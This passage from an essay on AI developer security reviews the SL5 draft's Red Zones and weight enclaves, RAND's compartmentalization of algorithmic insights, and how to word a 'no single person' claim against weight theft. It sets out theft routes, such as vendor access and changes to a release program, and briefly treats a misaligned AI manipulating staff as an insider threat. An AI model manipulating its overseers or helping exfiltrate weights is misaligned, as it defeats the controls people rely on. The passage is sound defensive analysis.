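The SL5 draft, dated March 2026, combines many of these barriers. The nonprofit task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is meant to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state.

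Its rule for visitors is a good example of a safeguard that works without the developer knowing in advance who will have access. Every system with network access to the protected models has to be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area without windows or wireless devices. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. A repair technician the developer has never heard of would be subject to the same rule as its own engineers, though the rule still depends on an escort who can recognize a harmful repair.

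Inside the Red Zones, systems that use the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and signed code. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

For suppliers, Thiergart and colleagues rely more on lists and contracts. Developers should keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and investigate fourth and fifth parties. They should also give a clearance level to people at outside companies who develop critical hardware. One technical rule is closer to a barrier, requiring traffic between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, each made by a different company, so that a flaw in one company's device does not expose the traffic.

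The draft describes the preparation time and lost flexibility these safeguards would involve, but doesn't estimate their financial cost. Chipmakers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing starts, and companies have to build the facilities years ahead. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved on disks.

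The draft leaves open several questions about people with access. The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it wants. It also asks whether a company's certification of its own facilities means much. Under the draft, the chief security officer or a site manager certifies them, so one person might be able to approve a building with a gap in its barrier.

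Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI system as a kind of insider threat, but this version of their draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Two-person rules would make a manipulation attack harder, but a developer that follows the draft would still need its own evidence about how its staff respond to such an attack.

### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

Some assets are so small that securing files does not protect them. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to the RAND report. A person can explain some of them in a short conversation, so a limit of 32 kilobytes a second would not prevent their theft.

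Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights. Experts rated several as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, social engineering and approaches through former employees. The report also lists vendors as a way in, including cloud providers, consultants, security tools that can read code, and services such as Slack and GitHub where researchers discuss and store their work.

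The report's main answer is compartmentalization, dividing the insights so that nobody has all of them. Of its five security levels, the second relies on an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. The third adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment. At the fourth, the operating system enforces the separation, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read another's files. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels.

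An unknown spy could then take one compartment's insights but not the whole collection, though even one insight might be enough to matter. This protection depends on the compartments being separate in practice. If they all use the same chat service, one of its administrators might be able to read messages from every compartment, which is presumably one reason the report calls for few or no shared resources from the fourth level up.

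The first two levels cost little, and the third starts to slow people down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to change how a company works, limiting travel and remote work and possibly requiring government support. The fifth level includes on-site living quarters. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong protection is costly, but disagreed about whether it is worth the cost. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, which most of those from intelligence agencies considered essential.

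The recommendations draw on published cases, a workshop with 20 participants and eight interviews. These sources are a reasonable basis for deciding what to try first, but they don't show how well a compartmentalized AI company would resist a real attack.

### Three wordings of the claim

A developer can word the no-single-person claim to match the evidence it has.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
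|---|---|---|
| "None of our employees can cause a catastrophe alone." | A complete in-house map and tests of the developer's own approval systems | Everyone who works elsewhere |
| "No single person can cause a catastrophe, provided that these named suppliers' guarantees hold." | The in-house map, each supplier's guarantee with its dates and scope, and tests of the developer's side of each arrangement | Suppliers nobody named, and guarantees that turn out to be false |
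| "No copy of the weights leaves without approval from two independent organizations." | Proof that every route out passes both approvals, that the organizations are independent, and that no one person can alter the barrier | Catastrophes that don't require a copy |

The cloud engineer who can read memory and change network rules shows how much the wording matters. The first claim can still be true, because this engineer is not an employee. If the provider has wrongly guaranteed that no such engineer exists, the second claim is technically true because its condition is false, but it protects nobody. The third is false, because the engineer can send out a copy without anyone's approval. Since this engineer refutes only the third claim, that claim is the most informative about theft.

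The claim also doesn't cover unauthorized use, as in the Mythos case, or tampering, such as poisoned training data. A developer would need separate claims about each.

Two organizations are independent only if they do not share an owner, a login vendor, or a cloud whose administrators can act for both.

The third wording seems to remove the need for a list of people, but it only changes who has to be on it. Suppose one engineer at the developer maintains the program that checks both approvals before releasing a copy. The true rule is:

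copy leaves = (approval 1 AND approval 2) OR change to the release program

The engineer can cause the second alternative alone, so the claim is false even if both organizations approved every copy on record. To rule out such cases, the developer has to list everyone who can:

- change, sign or install the release program
- create, replace or back up a share of the key
- reconfigure or rewire the limit on outgoing data
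- reset an approver's login
- grant an emergency exception
- give orders to any of these people

Some of the people the map leaves out will work for suppliers. For example, an engineer who can sign firmware for the device that limits outgoing data can remove the limit, and may work for a company that has no contract with the developer.

This list should be much shorter than a list of everyone with access, at a guess a few dozen people rather than the thousands in Habryka's estimate. But each omission matters more, because anyone left off it might be able to remove the barrier, while most people left off the longer list could not get past it.

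A developer can shorten the list further by applying the two-organization rule to changes to the barrier, so that the engineer in the example can't install a new release program until both organizations have reviewed it. This is harder for physical work, since a technician can replace a cable without going through the software.

It can also extend the dummy-model exercise to people it can't name. A red team receives all the administrator credentials of one of the two organizations and tries to get the dummy out without the other's help. If the team fails, that is evidence that anyone else with those credentials would fail too, including people the map leaves out. The test doesn't cover someone at a third company whom neither organization thought to include.
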